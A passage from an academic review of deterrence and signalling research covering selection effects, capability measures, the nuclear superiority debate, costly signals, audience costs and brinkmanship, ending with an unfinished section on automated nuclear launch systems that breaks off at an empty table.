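A defender with an obvious interest is much safer, since 22 governments go ahead against it, compared with 76 against a defender whose interest is less obvious. Its counterthreats often fail, though, because the governments they would have frightened most easily never started a crisis. A researcher who studied only the counterthreats would therefore wrongly conclude that an obvious interest makes deterrence fail. Fearon says that credibility doesn't cause failure. In any single crisis, a more credible threat should still be more likely to work.

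The prediction also depends on when the challenger learns about the defender's interest. An alliance treaty is public before the crisis, so it influences which challengers enter. If the challenger learns only during the crisis that the defender cares a great deal, this can't have deterred it from entering, but should make the defender's threat more likely to succeed.

Fearon expects visible military strength to go with successful threats, unlike visible interest, which scares off all but the most determined challengers. His reason is that challengers also choose what to dispute. Few will go after a vital interest of a much stronger state. Most try for something distant that it may not bother to defend, so its crises resemble the first column of the table. Challengers will go after even the vital interests of a weak defender, and those crises resemble the second column. Strong defenders' success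 is usually explained by the challenger realising it would lose, but Fearon objects that the challenger could have worked that out before making the threat.

The July crisis of 1914 shows the same pattern within a single case. Serbia's mobilisation was believable but changed nothing, because German and Austrian leaders were already nearly certain that Serbia would fight rather than accept Austria's demands. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought Russia about as likely to fight as not, and Britain less likely. When a serious British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, he cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that an earlier British warning might have worked for this reason, even though German leaders doubted until 4 August that Britain would enter the war. The case illustrates the argument more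 than it tests it, because the actual British warning failed and nobody can know what an earlier one would have done.

### Huth and Russett's 58 crises

Fearon tested his argument on Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's dataset of 58 crises since 1885. In each crisis, one state threatened another, and a third state, the defender, responded with a threat on the victim's behalf. Huth and Russett judged that the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of them.

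Even this count is disputed. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the crises as real deterrence encounters, with at most two successes. They discarded most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack or that the defender intended to fight. Fearon points out that discarding half-hearted threats removes the opportunists, the challengers most likely to back down, so his theory predicts a low success rate among the remaining cases. Lebow and Stein blamed psychology, arguing that strongly motivated leaders ignore warnings or react violently to them. Both explanations predict a low success rate, so finding one doesn't show which is right.

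In 20 of the 58 crises, a minor power challenged a major one. The defender's threat worked in 18 of these, but in only 16 of the other 38. (Fearon's article prints 34 instead of 38, which must be a slip, since the dataset has 58 cases.) When Fearon included whether a minor power was challenging a major one in a regression with measures of the military balance, it was the only significant variable.

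When minor powers made threats and then backed down once a great power responded, they were probably testing whether the great power cared. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Kuwait became independent of Britain. Libya threatened to intervene in Chad in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and then let an earlier Libyan advance go unopposed. Huth's explanation was that a challenger gives way when the defender has enough troops available to blunt a quick attack. That would explain the pattern only if minor powers had repeatedly overlooked a great power's superiority and then noticed it as soon as the great power responded.

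The results for nuclear weapons are consistent with the same account. In the 24 crises after 1945, the defender's threat succeeded in 12 of the 15 cases where the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of the 9 where it did not. But Fearon found at most two crises, over Berlin and over the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu, in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to stop. He attributes the difference in success rates to what was at issue. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others, so challengers had more reason to doubt that a nuclear defender would fight.

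Fearon's evidence on interests is weaker. He took four measures of a defender's interest that were available before the crisis and checked whether they predicted which defenders would fight in the 24 cases where the threat had failed. He then checked how the same measures correlated with the threat's success across all 58 cases. If his argument was right, a measure that predicted fighting should also have predicted that the threat would fail.

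| Defender's link to the threatened state | Correlation with fighting | Correlation with a successful threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Close by land or a short stretch of water | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |

Three of the four change sign, as Fearon predicted, and he acknowledges that trade is an anomaly. But all the correlations in the last column are small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. The effect of alliances becomes significant only in a regression with nine variables, which is a lot for 58 cases. In the same regression, trade has a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one he predicted, and the effect of closeness is not significant. Fearon also has to explain why supplying more arms went with not fighting. He suggests that governments sometimes send weapons because they don't intend to send troops.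 This is plausible for the Soviet Union and Vietnam in 1979, but he offered the explanation after seeing the result.

Selection may also explain Huth's odd finding that both bullying and giving in hurt a state in later dealings with the same challenger. Fearon noticed that Huth compared states with either record to states that had no earlier crisis with the challenger. When Fearon compared the bargaining styles with one another, differences as large as those in the data would have appeared by chance about one time in three.

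Whether there had been an earlier crisis at all seemed to matter more. Fearon reports that threats failed in 2 of 18 cases without an earlier crisis and in 18 of 40 with one. These counts add up to 20 failures, but the dataset has 24, so the exact gap is uncertain. His explanation is that after one confrontation, each state knows the other cares about the issue, and a challenger that returns anyway is probably serious. This doesn't contradict Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that states that yield face more challenges, because they studied whether challenges occur, while Fearon studied their outcomes.

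The defender's conduct during the crisis also predicted the outcome. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender matched the challenger's military moves and when its diplomacy was firm but flexible. This is some of the better evidence that resolve matters once a crisis has begun, since a challenger learns something from such conduct that it didn't know when it made its threat.

If Fearon is right, capability has much of its effect before a crisis begins, by determining which interests states are willing to challenge. A study of who wins crises would miss most of that effect and give a poor estimate of how much a visible interest protects a state.

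### How well capability indices predict disputes

Most large studies measure capability with the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running American effort to collect data on wars. The index uses six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world totals,

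C = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6.

Researchers usually combine two states' scores into a capability ratio, C_A / (C_A + C_B). If A has 5 per cent of the world's capability on this measure and B has 1.25 per cent, the ratio is 0.8. For the Falklands War, the index would count Britain's larger economy and defence budget but not the 8,000 miles its ships had to sail. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, training and how much of its army a state can spare from other duties, and it gives population as much weight as military spending.

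In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found the capability ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. They then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. CINC fixes the weight of each component in advance, whereas an algorithm can learn from past disputes how the components combine, including whether extra soldiers matter more to a state that also has heavy industry.

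Carroll and Kenkel found that the DOE score was a better predictor than the old ratio, though according to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, they built it from the same data sources. So the raw figures on soldiers and steel contained useful information that was lost in the ratio, and the ratio's failure doesn't show that power is unimportant.

A strong cause can look weak when it is measured with a poor indicator. Suppose the side with more usable power wins 80 per cent of disputes, but an indicator of power correctly identifies that side only 60 per cent of the time. The side the indicator favours will then win 56 per cent of disputes (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). Anyone who took the indicator at face value would conclude that power predicts outcomes only slightly better than chance.

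Selection further weakens measured capability as a predictor of crisis outcomes, because governments that look weak and enter a dispute anyway tend to have some advantage that the index doesn't cover, such as a powerful ally or a much greater willingness to suffer. Even a perfect measure of military strength would therefore predict the outcomes of recorded disputes less well than those of disputes between randomly paired states.

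The DOE score could be an excellent forecasting tool and still not isolate the effect of power. The algorithm was trained on disputes that actually took place, so the score may reflect resolve as well as strength. For instance, if heavily industrialised states tended to enter disputes only over things they cared about, some of the effect of caring would appear in the score as an effect of industry.

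PoliSciData also reports that, with the new score, conflict is most likely when the state that receives fewer of the benefits has much more of the power. Such a state has both a reason to demand change and the means to press for it. Its greater power alone would be a worse guide to whether it would start a dispute.

### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Nuclear arsenals are easier to count than national power in general, but scholars disagree just as much about how they affect crises. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) pairs two widely discussed statistical studies from the same January 2013 journal issue that reached nearly opposite conclusions.

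*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examines 52 crisis dyads, or pairs of opposing nuclear-armed states. Kroenig found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces and selection into crises. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, also uses 52 dyads and reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

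In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat, unlike a deterrent one, is meant to make another state do something, such as hand over territory. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that compellence works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or carry out its threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are no use for seizing territory intact, and a state that used them to win a minor dispute would face an enormous political backlash.

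Kroenig studies whether a larger arsenal helps a state against a nuclear-armed opponent, while Sechser and Fuhrmann study whether having nuclear weapons at all helps a state get its demands met, whether or not the target has them. They also define success differently. Holding on to West Berlin would achieve a basic American goal, so Kroenig's approach would count it as evidence that superiority helps. Sechser and Fuhrmann would treat the same crisis as a failed demand by a nuclear state, the Soviet Union. Much of both results could be correct if nuclear weapons help states keep what they have but don't help them take things from others.

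Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that advocates of superiority ignore the distinction between deterrence and compellence, treating weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe as if they could also extract political concessions. The distinction is sound, but the two aims can be hard to separate in a real crisis. In 1962 the United States wanted to deter the Soviet Union from completing its missile bases in Cuba and to compel it to remove the missiles already there. It achieved both aims, but it also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. A dataset that records only a win or a loss omits much of this bargain.

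Kroenig's result is also less secure than a tenfold difference suggests. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed it in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that it did not hold up under reasonable changes to the coding of variables or the statistical model. They concluded that the original analysis had substantially understated its uncertainty. The 52 dyads are not independent, because each crisis supplies at least two, one from each side's point of view, and a victory for one side is usually a defeat for the other. For the inferior side to be ten times less likely to succeed, its chance of success has to be below 10 per cent. An estimate that low depends on very few victories, so recoding the outcomes of two or three crises could change it a great deal.

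Commentary from the Stimson Center similarly argues that conclusions about the nuclear balance depend on a few crises with serious risk-taking, and that the Congo and Angola are not among them. It notes that Kroenig's book and a 2017 book by Sechser and Fuhrmann examine many of the same cases but reach different conclusions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) offers a reason for such disagreements, arguing that nuclear crises work in different ways, so a study's answer will depend on which ones it includes. An average over several kinds of crisis might not describe any of them well.

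The selection problem also applies to Sechser and Fuhrmann's result. Suppose nuclear weapons are very good at extracting concessions, and weak targets give way as soon as a nuclear state hints at what it wants. Nuclear states would then not need to issue formal threats against those targets, and the recorded threats would mostly concern targets that had already decided to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann, like Kroenig, tried to account for selection, but a statistical correction can only use influences that researchers have measured.

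The case that nuclear superiority brings large advantages looks weak overall. Carnegie Endowment (2023), reviewing proposals to enlarge the American arsenal, also concluded that superiority has often failed to deliver the benefits its advocates promised. This does not mean that nuclear capability is irrelevant. Both sides of the debate could accept that a state unable to retaliate would bargain from a much worse position.

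In Kroenig's theory, nuclear superiority wins crises through resolve, so power and resolve are not simply rival explanations, though scholars often present them that way. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. A summary of his argument on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, calls this greater "effective resolve". It has the same effect as raising P, the payoff from a clash, in the stand-firm rule. That gives some reason to expect superiority to bring only a small benefit when war would be catastrophic for both sides.

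### What an independent measure of resolve would need

None of these studies can show whether resolve predicts crisis outcomes better than power does, because the measures of power are poor and none of the studies has a measure of resolve that is even that good. Kertzer complains that scholars often infer resolve from who won, but resolve inferred that way can't be used to forecast the next crisis.

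A usable measure must use evidence from before the outcome, and its coders should not know how the crisis ended. With Huth's measure of firm but flexible diplomacy, for example, a coder who knows that the challenger backed down may describe the defender's diplomacy as well judged, but may call similar conduct bullying or weak if war followed. The measure would then predict success partly because knowing the outcome influenced the coding.

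Researchers would also have to measure resolve separately from strength. Huth's "immediate balance" is the ratio of forces at the point of conflict just before fighting or retreat. It is used as a measure of capability, but Fearon observes that it also reflects the defender's willingness to resist, because the defender has chosen how many troops to send. Researchers could instead look at what a government sacrificed earlier for the same cause, or what its leaders told each other in private about the losses they would accept.

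A proposed measure of resolve should pass the kind of test Fearon applied to his indicators of interests. He tested them against the defender's decision whether to fight before using them to explain the challenger's decision whether to back down. If states that score high on a measure of resolve give in to pressure as often as states that score low, researchers have measured something other than resolve.

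Measuring *perceived* resolve is a separate task that requires evidence of what the other side believed. In July 1914, Kurt Riezler, an assistant to the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, recorded a conversation in which the chancellor went through the possible outcomes. Fearon uses this record to reconstruct how likely Bethmann Hollweg thought Russia and Britain were to fight. If the record is reliable, it is nearly ideal evidence, because it shows a decision-maker's beliefs before Russia and Britain had revealed what they would do. Few crises have comparable records, and existing archives come disproportionately from a handful of governments. Intelligence assessments and cabinet minutes could fill some of the gaps, provided that coders also recorded what the same people believed about the rival's military strength.

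Even good data on crises would leave out the disputes that never became crises. Researchers would also need estimates of capability and perceived resolve for the states in those disputes, so that they could predict first who makes a threat and then who gives way. They could test the model on disputes not used to build it, comparing forecasts based on capability alone, perceived resolve alone, and both together.

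## How states signal resolve, and when signals fail

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what a government will do. A *signal* is a statement or action whose meaning depends on convention, such as a diplomatic warning, and a government can send one just as easily when it doesn't mean it. An *index* is evidence that observers think an actor couldn't fake, or wouldn't find worth faking, because it seems tied to the actor's capabilities or intentions. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev likens this to the modern distinction between cheap talk and costly signalling.

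Indices can also mislead, because observers may be wrong about what a rival could fake. In autumn 1950 American leaders had to decide whether to send troops into North Korea. China had warned them not to, partly through a diplomatic channel they distrusted, so they looked for preparations that a country about to fight the United States could hardly avoid making. They saw no large Chinese force south of the Yalu River, no air-raid precautions in Beijing and no economic mobilisation. In late November their commanders believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea (Slantchev 2009, *Feigning Weakness*). The soldiers took mountain roads and hid by day, and any who had to march in daylight stood still when aircraft appeared.

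### What a signal has to cost

A signal separates resolute actors from irresolute ones if it costs more than an irresolute actor would gain by imitating it, but less than a resolute actor gains by sending it. If c is the cost of the signal, and G₁ and G₂ are the gains of the irresolute and the resolute actor,

G₁ < c < G₂.

Suppose A wants B to leave a piece of territory, and B will leave if it believes that A would fight. A resolute A values the territory at 10. If it can't convince B, it will fight, which is worth 3 to it after losses, so it gains 7 by convincing B. An irresolute A values the territory at 4 and gets nothing if B stays, so it would gain 4 by convincing B.

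A signal that lowers A's payoff by 5 leaves the resolute A with 5, which is more than the 3 it would get from fighting. The same signal would leave the irresolute A with −1, so only the resolute A sends it, and B can believe it. If the signal lowers A's payoff by only 2, both types send it and B learns nothing. If it lowers A's payoff by 8, neither type sends it.

B can also learn from a signal that some bluffers send. If all 20 resolute challengers in a pool of 100 send the signal, and 10 of the 80 irresolute ones do too, then 20 of the 30 senders are resolute. On seeing the signal, B should raise its estimate that a challenger is resolute from 20 per cent to 67 per cent.

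Paying money up front doesn't always signal resolve. Suppose the irresolute A wants the territory just as much as the resolute A but dreads war. It values the territory at 10 and gets nothing without it, so it would gain 10 by fooling B, while the resolute A still gains only 7. The irresolute A will therefore match any payment the resolute A is willing to make.

A signal that hurts only those who back down can still distinguish resolute states from irresolute ones. Suppose A publicly threatens war, its leader would lose 30 at home by backing down, and B resists with probability 0.3. An irresolute A would back down rather than fight, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 from making the threat and should stay quiet. A resolute A would fight if B resisted, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9, which is better than the 3 it gets from fighting. The threat is informative only because B might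 resist. If B were certain to give in, an irresolute A could bluff without risking the loss at home.

### Quek's four mechanisms

James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more. It classifies costs by whether the actor incurs them when signaling or later, and by whether the final cost depends on whether the actor carries out the threat.

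The right-hand columns of the table give the results of his experiments on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each read about one mechanism, with its cost to X given as 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

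| Mechanism | How the actor pays | Military example | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, with no way to recover the money | Building a nuclear base in an allied country | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Threatening war in public | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Running the base year after year | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
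| Reducible costs | Now, but it offsets the cost if it carries out the threat | Evacuating civilians before a war | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Instalment costs differ from sunk costs because a rival has to guess whether the payments will continue. Quek estimates that maintaining a NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year, and a later government could stop paying.

Reducible costs signal resolve by making war less painful for the actor that pays them, even if they don't improve its chance of winning. An evacuation, for example, wastes money if peace holds but saves lives if war comes. Kennedy sent such a signal during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he announced that the families of American personnel had left the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report just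 before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. But he had also just learned that American forces had gone on higher alert and that, according to an American journalist, an invasion was close, so his proposal can't be attributed to the hospital report alone.

In the experiments, threats with low sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs were no more credible than free threats. Their scores were slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance. Quek thinks this fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal shows that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a stronger one. High sunk costs clearly raised credibility, and high tied-hands costs raised it somewhat. The gain from high instalment costs was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels.

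Comparing the mechanisms with each other is riskier, because their scores differ even when the threat costs nothing. The four zero-cost versions scored between 3.11 and 4.45, so the wording alone made a bigger difference than a high cost did for three of the four mechanisms. Reducible costs look especially effective partly because their zero-cost version scored lowest. At a high cost, they did no better than tied hands.

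### Audience costs

An *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. In a 1994 article on domestic politics, Fearon argued that these costs are central to how crises unfold. A leader who makes a public threat shows resolve by risking this damage, and may also become more resolved, because backing down would now be worse. He expected democracies to benefit most, since their voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

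Audience costs require leaders to make threats clear enough that the public can catch them bluffing. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence that audience costs had affected real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason they give is that leaders rarely make such clear threats, preferring to keep their options open because they are still finding out how far the other side will go. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or what would trigger them. A leader who later wants to retreat can say that the rival's action wasn't the kind the warning covered, or that the response will come in some other form.

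Snyder and Borghard also found that voters cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Hawkish voters sometimes objected, but they would probably have objected to a retreat even if the leader had never made a threat. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and similarly concluded in 2012 that audience costs hardly played a role in any of them (quoted in Quek).

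Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that leaders who expect heavy punishment for bluffing won't bluff, so historians will find few who suffered for it. The shortage of punished leaders is therefore weak evidence against the theory. The shortage of clear threats is stronger evidence, because a leader who never makes a definite commitment hasn't made it harder to back down.

The rival must also understand that the leader would lose public approval by making a threat and not carrying it out. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Participants read about a dispute between the United States and an unnamed country over an American base in a neighbouring state. In some versions the country threatened to remove the base by force but did not act, and in others it neither threatened nor acted. The share who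 thought the country's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about the same for democracies (27.1 points) and dictatorships (30.0 points).

Participants also judged how likely an attack was before they learned that none came. A threat raised the share who expected an attack by 21.8 percentage points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. So Americans can recognise audience costs abroad, but they don't seem to give democracies the advantage that Fearon expected. Participants were asked directly what the other country's people would think, though, and a leader in a crisis may never consider it. Historical work cited by Takei and colleagues suggests that Khrushchev took little account of American domestic politics in 1962, even though Kennedy had announced the blockade of Cuba on television.

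### Threats that leave something to chance

A government can't easily convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war that would destroy it. Thomas Schelling's solution was brinkmanship, or "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes a step, such as moving forces close to the enemy's, that could lead to war by accident. It only has to accept a risk of war, which its rival must then share. The side willing to bear less risk should give way first.

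The arithmetic resembles the separation condition, with risk in place of money. Suppose two governments each value nuclear war at −1,000. The first values the disputed prize at 10, so it will accept a risk of war of up to about 1 per cent to get it. The second values the prize at 2 and will accept only about 0.2 per cent. A move that carries a 0.5 per cent risk of war but otherwise wins the prize is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 to the first government and about −3 to the second. Only the first would make the move, so making it is evidence that a government values the prize highly.

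The danger accumulates if neither side gives way. Ten such moves carry a combined risk of almost 5 per cent, far more than either government would have accepted at the start.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, accepts much of this logic but denies that states behave this way. He argues that governments avoid tying their hands because it could drag them into the wrong war. They write loopholes into alliance treaties, and they have not tried to make threats credible by letting computers start a war. They prefer to sink costs, which adds credibility but leaves them free to stay out. Reiter also claims that since 1945 states have never deliberately created a risk of accidental war to coerce a rival, and that accidental escalation to war has almost never happened.

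The rarity of accidental wars is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If each of 50 crises had carried a 1 per cent chance of accidental war, the chance of avoiding one in all 50 would still have been 61 per cent. Evidence about what leaders intended and feared is more useful. Brinkmanship could work even if the real danger were tiny, as long as the rival thought it was large. Reiter's most damaging claim is therefore that fear of accidental escalation has almost never made a state give in.

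### Mobilisation as a signal of resolve and a source of power

Mobilising troops costs money whether or not there is a war, so it looks like a sunk cost. Slantchev points out that it also makes victory more likely. This makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down, so mobilisation also ties the state's hands.

One of Slantchev's examples shows how a state can create resolve it didn't have. A defender holds territory it values at 0.6, and everyone knows that a challenger values it at 0.5. If the defender expected to fight, its best payoff would be −0.02, so it would rather give up the territory and get 0. But if it first spends 0.37 on troops, giving up would leave it with −0.37, and fighting would leave it with about −0.05. It would therefore fight. The challenger knows this and stays out, so the defender keeps the territory and ends up with 0.23.

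As with missile defences, the defender has become more resolved by Snyder and Diesing's definition but not by Kertzer's, so we can't tell from the example whether the challenger backed down because of the defender's resolve or its capability.

Uncertainty makes the same tactic dangerous. In another of Slantchev's examples, the defender doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The challenger finds fighting cheap. The defender does best by spending 0.25, and what happens next depends on the challenger:

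| Value of the territory to the challenger | What the challenger does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Does not mobilise | The defender keeps the territory |
| From 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilises enough to fight | War |
| Above 0.55 | Mobilises so heavily that the defender would rather not fight | The defender gives up the territory |

The overall chance of war is 19 per cent, rising to 30 per cent once the challenger mobilises. War occurs when the challenger wants the territory enough to fight for it but not enough to pay for overwhelming force. By the time fighting starts, the signals have shown each side that the other's threat is credible, but neither side has made war unpleasant enough to deter the other.

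Bluffing is possible when the challenger finds fighting expensive. The defender then expects fewer serious challenges and spends only 0.07. About 13 per cent of the challengers that mobilise against it are bluffing, but the defender gives way because the rest would fight. Spending about 0.28 would deter the bluffers, but the extra spending would outweigh the benefit.

In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser (2024) used new data on coercive threats and found that mobilising during a crisis makes compellent threats more effective, probably because it changes the local balance of military power. They found less support for the idea that mobilising works by making retreat politically embarrassing. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about small forces stationed abroad, which are meant to deter attack because their deaths would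 pull their home country into the war. It recommends sending enough troops to shift the local balance by themselves, because small deployments don't have the outsized effect that planners hope for.

This is some of the best evidence that much of the effect of apparent shows of resolve comes from capability. Perceived resolve could still be part of the explanation, because a stronger army also makes a state look more likely to fight. Quek's respondents found threats more credible when the sender had incurred a high cost that brought no military advantage, so cost alone can affect how people judge a threat, even if governments respond more to troops.

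Mobilisation, unlike a speech, also has practical value. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that it is a hedge because the troops are still useful if deterrence fails. A government may therefore mobilise mainly because it expects a war, so observers who treat every mobilisation as a signal will sometimes be wrong.

### Signals that rivals ignore

In online and laboratory experiments that Quek published in 2016, players with high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. But the players who received the threats were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid. Just over half gave way even to threats that cost nothing. The signal cost only 2 on a ten-point scale, and Quek's later experiments suggest that a more expensive signal might have worked better.

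Real leaders may be harder to persuade with signals than players in a game. Takei and colleagues cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A signal that would persuade a neutral observer may not persuade a leader with long-held beliefs about the adversary.

A private message sometimes succeeds without any show of force. In 1876 the Russian Tsar hoped that Germany would promise to stay neutral if he attacked Austria. Bismarck, the German chancellor, warned that he would not let Russia deal Austria a fatal blow. Trager quotes a Russian diplomat's account that Russia dropped the idea of declaring war because of this warning. The warning involved no troop movements, but it upset a friendly ruler, and the German ambassador reported that the Tsar was still disturbed days later. The warning could therefore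 satisfy the separation condition, because Germany would have had little reason to risk that friendship if it didn't care about Austria.

### Firmness that provokes

A rival can also believe a signal and become more hostile because of it. Jervis called this process the *spiral model* in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A government that fears attack builds up its forces and assumes its neighbour knows they are only for defence. The neighbour sees only the weapons and arms in response. The first government thinks nobody could honestly feel threatened by its modest precautions, so it concludes that the neighbour is planning an attack and arms further.

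Jervis contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which the danger comes from an aggressor who doubts that anyone will resist. The two models imply opposite policies. Concessions encourage an aggressor, while threats alarm a frightened state and make it more dangerous. It is hard to tell which model applies because a state that arms out of fear may buy the same tanks as one that arms for conquest.

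The earlier example of two actors who would both rather be careful than race fits the spiral model, because a display of firmness can start the race it was meant to prevent. A government in that position would do better to signal restraint, using a signal that an aggressor would lose too much by copying.

### Strength kept hidden

If China had sent its 300,000 troops into North Korea openly, it might have persuaded the Americans to stop well short of the Chinese border. Schelling found it hard to explain why China gave up this chance to deter them. Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state has two conflicting aims in a crisis. It wants its rival to think it is strong so that it can get a better deal. But if war comes anyway, it would rather the rival had thought it weak and failed to prepare.

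In his model, the rival can pay k for extra forces before the fighting starts. The extra forces reduce a weak opponent's chance of winning by w and a strong opponent's by s, and they are worth buying only against a strong one, so w < k < s. If the winner gets a prize worth 1 and p is the rival's estimate that its opponent is strong, the rival should buy them when

p > (k − w)/(s − w).

With w = 0.1, k = 0.2 and s = 0.3, it should arm once p is above 0.5. A strong state with a 0.7 chance of beating an unprepared rival would have only a 0.4 chance against a prepared one.

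Whether a strong state should show its strength then depends on how likely the display is to make the rival concede. Suppose war reduces the strong state's payoff by 0.1, and the rival will concede with a chance of 0.2 if the state hides its strength. Hiding is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.68. If showing strength raises the chance of a concession only to 0.4, showing it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.58, and the state should hide. If the display raises the chance to 0.7, showing strength is worth 0.79, and the state should show it. This simplifies Slantchev's model, in which a strong state sometimes reveals its strength by making a demanding offer and sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak state.

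China had good reason to value surprise in 1950. American aircraft could have destroyed its columns on the road, and China had tried hard to get Soviet air cover. If Washington had already decided to unify Korea, revealing the troops would have done little to deter the Americans and led to a stronger attack. Some historians explain the secrecy more simply, arguing that China wanted a fight and wasn't trying to deter anyone. Slantchev rejects this, but if they are right, no theory of feigned weakness is needed to explain why China hid its troops.

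His model still gives a reason not to treat silence as weakness. A resolute actor may withhold a signal it is able to send if the signal would also help its rival prepare for war. In such cases, silence doesn't show that an actor is irresolute, though the separation condition seems to imply that it does.

The same problem arises in peacetime with secret weapons and intelligence methods. Suppose a navy has learned to track a rival's missile submarines. If it keeps this secret, the rival will bargain in the belief that its submarines are still safe. But revealing it may lead the rival to build quieter ones. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more willing to reveal such a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Measured capability will therefore be least reliable for the advantages a rival could most easily counter,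 since states have the most reason to hide those.

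## Automated threats and language models in nuclear crises

One drastic way to make a nuclear threat believable is to let a computer launch the weapons if the rival crosses a line. The threat would then depend much less on whether the leader was willing to carry it out, so a state could gain credibility without becoming more resolved.

### Leaving the launch to a computer

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and communications with the leadership were down, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. The system was meant for retaliation after a nuclear attack, when a nuclear threat is easiest to believe even without automation.

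In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) consider a fully automatic system that backs a much less believable threat, meant to protect a conquest. Their argument extends the idea of tied hands. A leader who has threatened war in public can still back down and accept the political damage, and an officer with authority to launch can still refuse. A computer doesn't factor in the consequences unless programmed to, so the rival has less reason to hope that the threat won't be carried out.

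In the stand-firm rule, the machine raises q, the rival's estimate of the chance that the threatener will carry out its threat. A timid leader could gain as much from this as a bold one, if they dared to switch the machine on. But the machine raises q only if the rival believes that nobody will switch it off.

### How people responded to an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces there or use strike aircraft against them. One version of the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of either action. Some of those who saw the nuclear threat read that he had ordered the Russian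 military to carry it out, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangements, which removed a doubt that a real rival would probably have.

Respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should help cross it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

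| Sample | Credibility | Effectiveness | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
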